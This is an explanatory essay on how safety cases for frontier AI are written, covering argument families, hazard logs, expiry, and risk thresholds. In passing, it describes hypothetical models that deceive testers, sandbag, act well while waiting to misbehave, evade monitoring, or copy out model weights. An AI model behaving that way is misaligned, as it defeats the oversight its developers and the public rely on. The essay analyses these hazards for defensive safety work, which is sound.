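# What frontier AI safety cases should contain and how they can be used

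## What a safety case is and which questions have no agreed answer

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft for decades, usually before a major decision such as whether to build or license something. More recently, researchers, governments and AI companies have begun trying to write them for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. They are worried that such a model could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

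In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues wrote that there was "still little clarity" about what such cases would look like and how anyone could use them. Much of the later literature starts from their paper, including work that criticizes it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan quote that line but dispute how AI researchers have approached safety cases since.

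### The four parts of a case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds: what the system is, who can access it and how, what period is covered, and which later changes would require the case to be rewritten. The objectives define what "safe enough" means. The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and explain why the evidence supports those claims. The evidence can be test results, expert judgements, mathematical models or records of company procedure. The developer bears the burden of proof because the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

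The paper's own sketch concerns an imaginary model of a familiar kind. It has a trillion parameters, and its developer trained it on web text with 10^26 computing operations and then tuned it with human feedback. Anyone with a free account can send it requests over the internet, and a second AI system monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope includes all of this, plus a margin for a year of improvement in prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and for further training worth over 10% of the original computation. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

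The objective in the sketch is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million per year. The sketch argues that the model is too weak to do such harm even if it tried, and translates this into red lines, which are levels of dangerous ability that the model must not cross. As evidence, the developer would supply a report on how it identified the risks, a record of the expert consultation that set the red lines, test results and the script that produced them, a report from outside red-teamers (people whose job is to attack the system), and a forecast of what later enhancements will add to the model's abilities.

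The tests on that list measure whether the model can do certain tasks. Nothing on it measures a probability of one in ten million, so that estimate has to rest partly on expert judgement. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like this would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems. They expected early cases to use looser objectives, such as staying below a capability threshold, and to move towards direct estimates of risk as methods improved.

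### How it differs from the documents companies already publish

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for severe risks across all its models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. A developer can build a safety case around the thresholds in its framework. According to Buhl and colleagues, it must then show that it followed the framework and also justify the framework itself, by explaining why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to release in the chosen way.

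A system card is the document a developer releases alongside a model, with a description and test results. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already make a safety argument, that the model is too weak to do harm, but leave readers to infer it from the results. A risk report is closer to a safety case because it assesses the risks of the developer's models. However, it need not conclude that they are safe enough, and a developer could honestly publish one with an alarming conclusion. A safety case does have to support the conclusion that they are safe enough, so a developer whose argument fails does not have one.

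### Where the method comes from, and how engineers draw it

Safety cases were formally introduced in the UK nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Nuclear sites still hold their licences under that year's Nuclear Installations Act, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires licensees to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The practice is probably older. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces it to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and places its conceptual basis in the 1990s. *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, credits the disasters at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976 with spreading the approach to other hazardous plants. The defence, aerospace and self-driving car industries adopted it later. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety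 cases improve safety, although most practitioners consider them effective.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, and two notations dominate. Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE) comes from the British firm Adelard. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, an argument describes the approach to supporting it, and evidence is a pointer to the supporting document. A small safety argument for a chatbot, in that form, might run like this:

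- Claim: until next June the model, as offered to anyone with an account, does not enable a novice to carry out a major cyberattack.
  - Argument: consider each route by which the model could supply what a novice lacks.
    - Claim 1: the list of routes omits nothing important. Evidence: the risk identification report and the experts' comments on it.
    - Claim 2: the model fails the test tasks that stand in for each route, even after extra training on them. Evidence: the evaluation report.
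    - Claim 3: no improvement before June will change that. Evidence: the forecast of gains from new tools and prompts.

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims are called "goals", the argument is a "strategy", and evidence is a "solution". The details about June and account-holders go into separate "context" boxes. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering association, publishes the rules. Its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) added a way to show objections in the diagram next to the claims they challenge.

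Either notation makes gaps easier to spot. A reviewer could accept every report in the example and still ask whether a model that fails the stand-in tasks is unable to help with the attack. No claim in the tree covers that step, so the writer needs to add one. Adelard allows writers to leave out the argument and attach evidence directly to a claim when the approach is straightforward or the audience understands it well. Frontier AI rarely meets either condition, and Feakins and colleagues criticize a published template on cyber risk for leaving out the argument.

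### Four families of argument

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the usual terms for the arguments in the middle of the case. It sorts the arguments a developer can make into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A red team works out how a user, or the model itself, might cause it. The team then designs "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model that cannot do them cannot carry out those plans either. If the model fails the tasks even after being trained on them, the argument succeeds, provided that three conditions hold. The training must have brought out whatever ability the model had, the model must not acquire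 the ability during deployment, and the red team must be roughly as inventive as the people it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues thought the last condition could be difficult to justify.

In a control argument, or safeguard argument, the developer accepts that the model might cause the harm if left unrestricted, and argues that the measures around it prevent this. For instance, a model with free access to the internet might be able to develop a weapon, but monitoring stops it. The developer assumes that some users and some copies of the model will pursue their best available plan for causing harm, and has to show that the measures would stop every such plan.

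A developer who makes a trustworthiness argument accepts that the model could cause the catastrophe but argues that it will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. The evidence comes from observing the model in many circumstances, and deployment can differ from all of them. Users may collectively search harder than the testers did for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. An input that triggers disastrous behaviour may also be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use. Worse, a model could be behaving well while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues judged that ruling this out for advanced systems would probably require fundamental research advances.

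Deference arguments are for systems too complex for people to assess. AI advisers assert that the system is safe, and the developer shows that the advisers' judgements are at least as reliable as those of human decision-makers. This requires a successful trustworthiness argument about the advisers, so deference arguments have all the difficulties of trustworthiness arguments.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly the order given as models grow stronger. They also rated sixteen specific arguments on whether a developer could make them soon, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None earned full marks on all three. Later that year, Buhl and colleagues took the similar view that developers could already make reasonable inability arguments, but that methods for supporting other arguments were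 not well established.

### Why reactor practice does not simply carry over

A reactor does one job in one place, and physicists can explain why it behaves as it does. A frontier model is general-purpose, and developers have mostly released it for open-ended use, so nobody can list every way it might do harm. Developers can observe what the model does but can't explain the mechanisms behind it, and Buhl and colleagues point out that many standard risk assessment techniques don't work as a result. New abilities and uses can also emerge after release.

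A sufficiently capable AI model might also change its behaviour to pass an evaluation, a problem that rarely arises in other industries. Nuclear engineers have settled guidance on what an adequate safety case contains, but writers of AI safety cases have no established method and no agreed standard for adequacy. Experts already disagree about how much assurance existing techniques provide, and Buhl and colleagues expected that disagreement to widen. Safety-case practice from other industries is still useful, and Feakins and colleagues argue that far more of it transfers to AI than AI researchers have so far used.

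### The open questions, in the order a writer meets them

The UK government's AI Security Institute has made the most sustained attempt to find out where the arguments fail. In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), it announced a programme of safety case sketches for models more advanced than any then existing, focusing on loss of human control. It reasoned that full cases for such models were not yet possible, but that a detailed guess at one part of a case is easier to check for flaws than a high-level argument. Its first partners included Apollo Research, Redwood Research and two frontier AI companies. One of the sketches that followed, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), covers a training method in which AI systems argue against each other. The sketches also serve as research plans. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the institute's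 alignment team breaks a broad safety claim into sub-problems that people can work on in parallel.

*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), another paper from the institute, argued for the method and set out its open problems. In the post introducing the paper, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues conceded that nobody yet knew how to write a robust argument that a frontier system is safe, so nobody could write a full and correct safety case.

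The first difficulty in writing a safety case is deciding what it covers. It could concern a training run, a public release or use inside the company, and it needs a list of harms and an end date. Buhl and colleagues noted that general release makes the scope very broad, and that developers may have to limit themselves to cases for specific applications if they cannot support anything wider.

The writer then has to state the top-level claim, and the institute lists how to specify it as an unknown. The early papers suggest very different thresholds. Clymer and colleagues offered 0.1% over a deployment window as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe, where a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one in ten million chance per year of 1,000 deaths. If the window lasts a year, the two figures differ by a factor of ten thousand.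 Both papers gave their figures as illustrations and did not derive them.

The choice of argument depends on disputed facts. AISI recorded that researchers differ widely on whether capable models will try to subvert the measures meant to contain them, whether people with AI assistance can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and whether formal proofs of safety are practical at the scale of these models. If a writer takes a side on the first question, some readers will disagree before they see any evidence.

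The largest group of open questions concerns evidence. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues ask how far anyone can rely on capability evaluations, whether testers bring out a model's full ability, whether future models could sandbag (deliberately underperform), and how far results generalise beyond the test. No one knows how to quantify the confidence an argument deserves. Failed attacks are especially hard to interpret, because a red team's failure is evidence of safety only if the developer can also show that the team was capable and had good reason to try. The institute was also unsure how much formal structure to impose on these arguments and which notation to use. That question seems the least urgent, since the institute says most of the crucial details will rest on scientific debate whatever the layout.

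Someone other than the writer should then try to find flaws in the case. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a red team that either rejects the case with comments or passes it to a decision-maker. There is no agreement on who should be on that team, because more independent reviewers tend to know less. An ethics board, for example, is more independent of the project than the company's own safety staff, but it may have less time and less hands-on experience with the models.

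The last step is the decision, which raises the question of how much weight a safety case should have. Some people doubt that writing one helps at all. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI control, has objected that asking people to argue that a model is safe harms their thinking, and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Buhl and colleagues advised developers to start writing safety cases at once, because practice would improve the method, but warned decision-makers not to rely on the results until the method was more robust and reviewers had enough capacity. They offered no test for when those conditions have been met.

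## Choosing the decision, the hazards and the period the case covers

### Which decision the case supports

A developer could write a safety case for any of several decisions about the same model: whether to start the training run, then whether to let its own staff use the model, and later whether to release it. The hazards depend on the decision. A model that only staff can use will not help a stranger make a weapon unless somebody steals it, but it may work inside the company's network, where it could do damage that a chatbot on a public website could not. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that breaks into the developer's servers and copies out the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of other, more powerful systems.

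Most early writers nevertheless assumed the decision was about deployment, and usually about public release. Buhl and colleagues used deployment as their main example and mentioned training runs only in passing. Clymer and colleagues also covered only deployment, but they included internal use, such as a company using a powerful model to automate its machine learning research. They thought others could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training.

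Starting with release was practical because developers already publish test results at that point and have a finished model to test. An inability argument, which claims that the model is too weak to do harm, depends on such tests. Before training begins, a developer making this argument has to rely on forecasts, for example by extrapolating from the relationship between computing power and abilities in earlier training runs.

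But by the time of release, the developer has already made many of the choices that determine how dangerous the model is. For example, weapons-related text is best kept out of the training data before training starts. Feakins and colleagues add that a new architecture might perform better but reason in a form that people cannot follow, and that managers ought to weigh that danger before anyone builds it. If the question first comes up in a release case, the company must either abandon a model it has already paid for or find an argument for releasing it, and that pressure makes it harder to write an honest case.

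The remedy is to start writing the case earlier. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to sketch the intended argument during development, use it to choose safeguards such as data filtering, look for gaps, and keep records that may later serve as evidence. They note that nuclear regulators commonly comment on early drafts. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues imagine an engineering team that could consult the unfinished case before deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests about stealing money from a bank.

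Researchers disagree about whether this should be one case or several. Hilton and colleagues propose a separate "pretraining safety case", but Feakins and colleagues object that this separates steps that affect one another. Their objection is reasonable, but the developer must decide whether to train the model long before it has one to release, so some document has to support that decision. The developer can reduce the problem by reusing claims and evidence from the earlier case in later ones. For example, a record of how it filtered the training data can support the decision to train, and later the decision to release if tests on the finished model confirm that the filtering worked.

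### Starting from capabilities or from hazards

The writer also has to choose which harms the case will address. Most frontier AI work starts from a list of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Such a list is appealing because people can test a model for the capabilities on it. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), named after a level in the company's safety framework, describes a hypothetical model whose developers can no longer rule out at least one such capability.

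Focusing on capabilities also leaves out some risks. Buhl and colleagues did so because the companies' safety frameworks did, but they acknowledge that capabilities are far from the only risk factor, and mention failures in high-risk settings and the diffuse effects of widespread use. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is one risk this focus can miss. Feakins and colleagues point out that it could amplify bias or cause psychological harm, yet it is hardly an ability for which a company would set a threshold.

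Safety engineers start from the harm. They call a potential source of harm a hazard, an event that can cause harm a hazardous event, and the combination of a harm's probability and severity its risk. They describe the system and its setting, list the hazards, and try to eliminate each one. Where they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and someone with the authority to do so (the "risk owner") decides whether to accept what remains. They repeat this as the system changes, and keep track of it in a hazard log, which links each unacceptable hazard to the actions meant to deal with it. A chatbot's log might contain this entry:

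- Hazard: the model agrees with users' false beliefs in order to please them.
- Hazardous event: a user who is losing touch with reality receives encouragement and acts on it.
- Action: the post-training team retrains the model against flattery and tests it on long conversations.
- Status: open until the risk owner has seen the test results.

Such a log can show when a fix for one hazard makes another worse. In an example by Feakins and colleagues, a model has learned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from training data too large for anyone to clean completely. The developer uses human feedback to train it to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training sometimes fails, the developer adds deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. But training on human feedback can also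 make a model more sycophantic, so the risk owner has to decide whether to accept the added sycophancy.

Clymer and colleagues take this approach in their framework, which they modelled on Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, a method in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The developer first defines the whole system and its setting, then names the unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the server. Next it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that companies with permission to modify the model will obey the terms of service. It then divides the system into subsystems, such as one copy of the model plus a filter on its outputs, and asks how each could cause an unacceptable outcome, alone or together with others. A safety case that starts from harms can still rely on capability tests, because the developer has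 to work out what a subsystem would need to be able to do to cause them.

It is hard to know whether a list of hazards is complete when a system has open-ended uses. Feakins and colleagues admit that it is unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify. They give critical transport infrastructure and public access over the internet as examples of settings a case might cover. In the transport setting, engineers could study what the model controls and what happens if it goes wrong, but users with public access can ask for almost anything.

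Limiting the safety case to one application makes the analysis manageable, but the developer may have to explain how it will prevent other uses. For example, people will still describe their symptoms to a chatbot even if its safety case excludes medical diagnosis.

### What safety engineers object to

The fullest criticism of AI safety cases so far is a paper by Feakins and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in conference proceedings that July. They list thirteen papers and company policies as examples of work on AI safety cases, and report that none of the work they cite in this area had been formally peer reviewed. Their main objection is that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries but don't use the methods behind that record. If none of those methods carries over, the record is no reason to use safety cases for AI.

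Feakins and colleagues think the most serious omission is the development process. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one step. In AI safety cases, by contrast, the developer mostly looks for problems in a finished model and calls it safe if it can't find any. They say no other safety-critical industry would accept this.

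This criticism is too harsh as a description of the general advice. Buhl and colleagues describe the safety case as a living document that the developer builds from the design stage onwards, and Feakins and colleagues concede that the Buhl and Hilton papers both discuss development, though briefly. The AI Security Institute's debate sketch is entirely about a training method. The criticism better fits most of the other worked examples, which tend to begin with an existing model.

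The disagreement about organisations is sharper. Feakins and colleagues read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about organisational and training culture matter only for systems with low capabilities. The engineers suggest instead that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more it matters that a careful organisation runs it. They offer no evidence for this, but it is plausible. When nobody can inspect the reasons for a model's behaviour, much of the remaining evidence depends on whether the people who tested it did so thoroughly and reported what they found.

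Another objection is that AI researchers choose their hazards unsystematically. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, while others consider only scheming or superintelligent models. Feakins and colleagues ask in their preprint whether goal misspecification, where the developer gives a model the wrong objective, becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions in damage, or only when the model is also superintelligent and scheming, and who decides. The published version omits this passage.

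A case can reasonably cover only catastrophes if it states that limit. The objection is stronger against a case that lists hazards without explaining how the writer chose them, because a reviewer can't tell whether the writer considered a missing hazard and dismissed it or never thought of it.

The complaints about notation are less convincing. They criticize a cyber risk template for resting the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, but at its lowest level their own example also rests a claim, about filtering training data, directly on a test result. The important difference is how much the reader has to infer. A measured drop in harmful answers comes close to showing that filtering reduces them, but any set of tests is very far from showing that there is no risk.

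They also object to Clymer and colleagues' recommendation to turn guidelines for safety cases into fixed rules where possible, since safety cases exist partly to avoid rigid rules. The two positions are compatible if the rule comes from an argument and changes when the argument does. For example, Clymer and colleagues discuss a rule that a company must secure a model's weights once the model can survive and copy itself on the internet. A writer could state the reasoning behind that rule in a few lines, and a reviewer could check whether that reasoning still applied.

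Feakins and colleagues' last charge is that these habits could lead to "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the organisation already wanted to do. They take the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. They credit AI researchers with rigorous testing and don't accuse them of aiming for paper safety. But they cite as a warning sign a 2025 paper by Dillon Bowen and colleagues, which took safety cases to mean that a developer need only confirm one compelling argument before "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues consider this a misreading of British military practice, though they suspect that the AI literature may have encouraged it.

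The engineers also claim that Ryan Greenblatt unintentionally supports their position. He argues that developers should concentrate on evidence, and they reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect it throughout development. This doesn't answer his worry about people's thinking, because a team could spend years gathering evidence with the conclusion already in mind.

### An example argument about deception and weapons

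Feakins and colleagues drew an argument in Goal Structuring Notation to show what they would prefer. Its top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated setting. Under that claim they list hazardous events and develop two. One is that the model gives users CBRN material inappropriately or by mistake. The other is deceptive alignment, which overlaps with scheming. Roughly, it means that a model behaves as intended during training to hide that its aims are different. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, so the diagram includes two published versions, and whoever writes the safety case has to pick one.

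For each hazardous event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. In the CBRN branch, the developer shows that:

- it filtered the training data, and the model gives fewer harmful answers than earlier models
- later training reduces them further
- written rules help to block jailbreaks, as measured by how many hours red-teamers need to find one
- monitoring catches dangerous outputs after release
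- only identified organisations or researchers can fine-tune the model.

The branch on deceptive alignment relies on less familiar evidence. The developer shows that its training made the model's stated reasoning more faithful to how it reaches answers. Researchers examine the model's internals to estimate how often it recognizes that it is being tested. Another model monitors for deceptive behaviour. After release, the developer checks a sample of user conversations for unfaithful reasoning and compares the results with human judgements.

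This layout does include development, so a reviewer can see that filtering the training data and monitoring after release protect against the same event, and can ask whether the monitoring would be enough if the filtering turned out to be weak. A reviewer might never think to ask this about a release case built only on tests of the finished model.

But the example is a template that leaves most of the difficult parts blank. It gives results as "X%", and none of its claims specifies how large X must be. Suppose the earlier model gave 1,000 dangerous answers a month and filtering cuts that by 90%. The new model still gives 100, and whether that counts as "sufficiently controlled" depends on what somebody could do with them. In the other branch of the argument, a model that was deceiving its developers might do well on some of the measures.

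The list of hazardous events ends in "etc.", and the diagram marks where to justify confidence that the list is complete but gives no justification. This suggests that hazards are hard to choose as much because of general-purpose AI as because of researchers' unfamiliarity with safety engineering. It is not a refutation, since Feakins and colleagues present their example as an illustration and plan to develop it.

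### How long the case stays valid

Clymer and colleagues tie a safety case to a "deployment window", the period during which the system operates in the stated setting. A developer who wants to extend the window must go through a new assessment, much as companies in other industries must renew their certificates. Buhl and colleagues mention two years as a possible period.

An expiry date is not enough, because a case can fail well before that date. Users discover new jailbreaks, and a model that keeps learning after release might gain abilities it lacked during testing. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that couldn't help make a biological weapon until its developer trained it on hundreds of conversations with biology professors, from which it inferred the missing steps.

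Safety engineers call a case that is updated to reflect such changes a dynamic safety case. Habli co-wrote a paper on the subject with Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai before he turned to frontier AI. In 2008, Tim Kelly used the term "shelf-ware" for a case that is not kept up to date.

Buhl and colleagues explain how a frontier AI developer might do this. The developer picks indicators, which are measurements that bear on particular claims in the case, and tracks them after release. For example, if the case claims that the model refuses harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer measures the actual rate. It updates the case at regular intervals, or when something happens that could undermine it, such as a new jailbreak or a major improvement to the tools around the model. Because each indicator is connected to a claim, staff can follow the argument upwards from that claim when the indicator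 gets worse and see what else is in doubt.

The chatbot argument in the previous section can serve as an example. It held until June, and one of its claims was that no improvement before then would enable the model to pass the cyberattack test tasks. With invented numbers, the developer might plan as follows:

- Claim: better tools and prompts will not bring the model to the danger level before June. The case sets that level at 20 of the 40 test tasks. The model completed 4 at release, and the developer forecast at most 10 by June.
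- Indicator: the number of tasks the model completes when staff repeat the tests each month with the best tools available to the public.
- Value that voids the claim: 11 or more.
- Action: the company immediately stops adding tools to the model, repeats the tests with more effort at elicitation, and makes a new forecast. If the model reaches 20, the company withdraws it until it can support a safeguard argument instead.

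The limit is 11 because the claim rests on the forecast. If the model reaches 11, it is still well below the danger level of 20, but the forecast was wrong, and the developer has no other reason to expect the model to stay below 20 until June. The gap between 11 and 20 gives the developer time to respond. Clymer and colleagues call this kind of gap a margin of safety.

If attackers have better tools than the company's testers, the monthly count in such a plan stays low while the real danger grows. The count will also vary by chance, so staff would need to repeat each test several times before acting on a small change.

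When the trigger is an event, the response depends on what the case assumed. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe an incident team that finds a jailbreak on social media and consults the case written at release. If that case assumed that a few jailbreaks would succeed and that monitoring would catch the people using them, the team may only need to check that the monitoring works. If it assumed that nobody would find a jailbreak, the argument has failed and the developer has to rewrite it.

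All of this requires that the developer can still act. Clymer and colleagues note that a company can take back a model that has become dangerous only if its weights are secure. If the company has published the weights, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded when a later test goes badly. A case for publishing the weights therefore has to hold for as long as anyone might run the model, including with tools not yet invented, and it needs a much larger margin of safety from the start.

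## Choosing what counts as safe enough

The top-level claim of a safety case has to specify how safe the system must be. A writer can set a fixed limit on risk, promise to reduce risk as far as is reasonable, compare the model with some baseline, or set a limit on its capabilities. The same model can pass one standard and fail another. For example, a model that helps criminals no more than competing models do would pass a comparison with them, even if all of them far exceed a fixed limit on risk.

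### An absolute limit on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit is a risk threshold. It requires the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be below one in ten million (10^-7) per year. To meet it, the writer of a safety case has to identify the ways the model could cause such an event, estimate the probability of each, and show that the total is below the limit.

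This standard addresses the harm itself, and it lets a company compare cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units. Koessler and colleagues add that setting the limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The company can still skew the estimate, though, and estimates for frontier AI are unreliable because there have been few incidents to learn from. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, so that no one person produces the final figure.

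The period a limit covers also matters. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning, but it would exclude harm from a weapon that takes three years to build.

A limit that looks strict for one model may be less strict for an industry. If fifty models each just meet a limit of 10^-7 per year, the expected number of such events is 5 × 10^-6 per year. The chance of at least one event can't exceed that number, whether or not the models fail independently. Koessler and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and colleagues of regulators' limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths. The UK figures come from the Health and Safety Commission and cover the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss environment office's figures cover fixed installations and tunnels.

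| Annual chance of an event with 1,000 deaths | Level |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | UK: unacceptable |
| 1 in 200,000 | Fifty models, each at the illustrative limit |
| 1 in 1 million | UK: acceptable |
| 1 in 10 million | One model at the illustrative limit |
| 1 in 1 billion | Switzerland: unacceptable |
| 1 in 100 billion | Switzerland: acceptable |

By the UK figures, the risk from one model is well within the acceptable range, while the combined risk from fifty falls between acceptable and clearly unacceptable. By the Swiss figures, the risk from a single model is a hundred times the acceptable level. Neither regulator had a product with users all over the world in mind.

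Nobody is responsible for the combined risk of the fifty models. The risk owner that Feakins and colleagues describe accepts the residual risk of one system, so every developer could write a sound safety case while the combined risk exceeded what the public would accept. Keeping the total at 10^-7 would limit each model to 2 × 10^-9 if the allowance were split equally, and someone would have to decide whether a research prototype deserves the same share as a chatbot with a hundred million users. A developer could also exploit a per-model limit by splitting one product into five specialised models, each with its own allowance.

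US regulators faced a smaller version of this problem with rocket launches. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total about the same. A regulator could likewise set one limit for the combined risk from all of a company's models.

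Another weakness of the illustrative limit is that an event with a billion deaths counts the same as one with a thousand. At a chance of 10^-7 per year, the smaller event would on average cause one death every 10,000 years, and the larger one a hundred deaths every year. Regulators commonly set a separate limit for each level of severity, and a developer could do the same.

Limits on the risk to any one person would not help much. Many regulators set that limit at one in a million per year. A product that put everyone on Earth at exactly that risk would kill about 8,000 people a year.

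### As low as reasonably practicable

Many industries set two limits on risk. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Below the lower limit, the operator doesn't have to do anything more. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The rule comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The UK nuclear industry sets the limits for risk to a member of the public at one in 10,000 and one in a million per plant per year.

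A writer using this standard has to list the further measures the developer considered and justify rejecting each one. The advantage is that the developer must keep improving safety even after risk falls below the upper limit. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues say the standard is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP for frontier AI partly because of how it handles extreme harms. Because the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, no ordinary risk assessment could approve a model with even a negligible chance of causing one. They argue that ALARP eases this problem by letting the risk owner deploy the system once further risk reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

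But this doesn't work if the harm is infinite, because any reduction in its probability would be worth any finite cost. So the risk owner has to put a finite value on the catastrophe, and the answer depends almost entirely on that value. Suppose extra monitoring would cut the annual chance of a catastrophe from ten in ten million to five in ten million, and the risk owner values a life at $10 million. If the catastrophe would kill 1,000 people, the monitoring is worth $5,000 a year, and the developer can easily justify leaving it out. If it would kill a billion, the monitoring is worth $5 billion a year.

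The developer also estimates the drawbacks, and it might count falling behind a rival as one of them. A company that does little safety research will have fewer practicable measures to adopt, because it can only install safeguards that exist.

### Comparison with a baseline

Safety cases for self-driving cars often claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. This standard is easy to explain and doesn't require agreement on an absolute number for acceptable risk. It suits tasks that people already do, but a chatbot that answers millions of strangers' questions about chemistry has no obvious human counterpart.

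Misuse risk is usually compared with the risk in a world without the model. The extra harm the model causes is its marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the right measure for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as an AI system escaping human control. They also want the increase stated in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

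The writer of a safety case has to show what attackers could achieve without the model, for instance by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only baseline tools. The result depends on which tools are in the baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that tests AI models. Google DeepMind also uses a baseline without generative AI for its first capability level for these weapons.

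If the baseline instead includes the latest models, it rises with every release. Suppose each new model makes attacks 10% more likely than they were before its release, and each developer considers a 10% increase acceptable. After ten releases, attacks are 2.6 times as likely, although every developer met its standard. A company that counted its own earlier models in the baseline could cause the same increase alone by releasing improvements in small steps.

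A fixed baseline prevents this, but it only measures how much danger AI has added since 2021. A developer may also want to know whether withholding this particular model would make anyone safer today, so a careful writer would report both comparisons.

### Capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk

Companies mostly use capability thresholds because testers can measure what a model can do much more reliably than they can estimate how many people it will kill. For the same reason, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. To use a threshold in a safety case, the writer shows either that the model is below it or that the model is above it and has adequate safeguards.

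An example with invented numbers shows how the limit of 10^-7 might work. Suppose ten groups a year try to build a weapon with the model's help, and one in a thousand of those that get the missing knowledge goes on to kill 1,000 people. The chance that the model supplies the knowledge to any given group must then be at most one in 100,000. If a hundred groups try, it must be at most one in a million. No ordinary set of test questions can establish such a low probability directly, and intelligence agencies know more than AI companies do about the number of groups.

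A threshold set without this kind of reasoning may be too strict or too lax. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to severe harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. The danger from a given capability also changes if more people want to misuse it or if society's defences improve.

Precise numbers don't solve this problem. Under xAI's policy, as METR quotes it, a model is acceptable for release if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test. If a model answered one in 20 at random, someone who asked in 20 different ways would have a 64% chance of getting an answer. The policy's figure is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how much harm would follow.

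The larger difficulty comes when a model crosses the threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model at that level needs stronger safeguards, but the company needs another standard to decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

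The companies state that standard in words. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a model at the High level is deployed. Models at the Critical level also need such safeguards during development. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case showing that mitigations have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to "an acceptable level".

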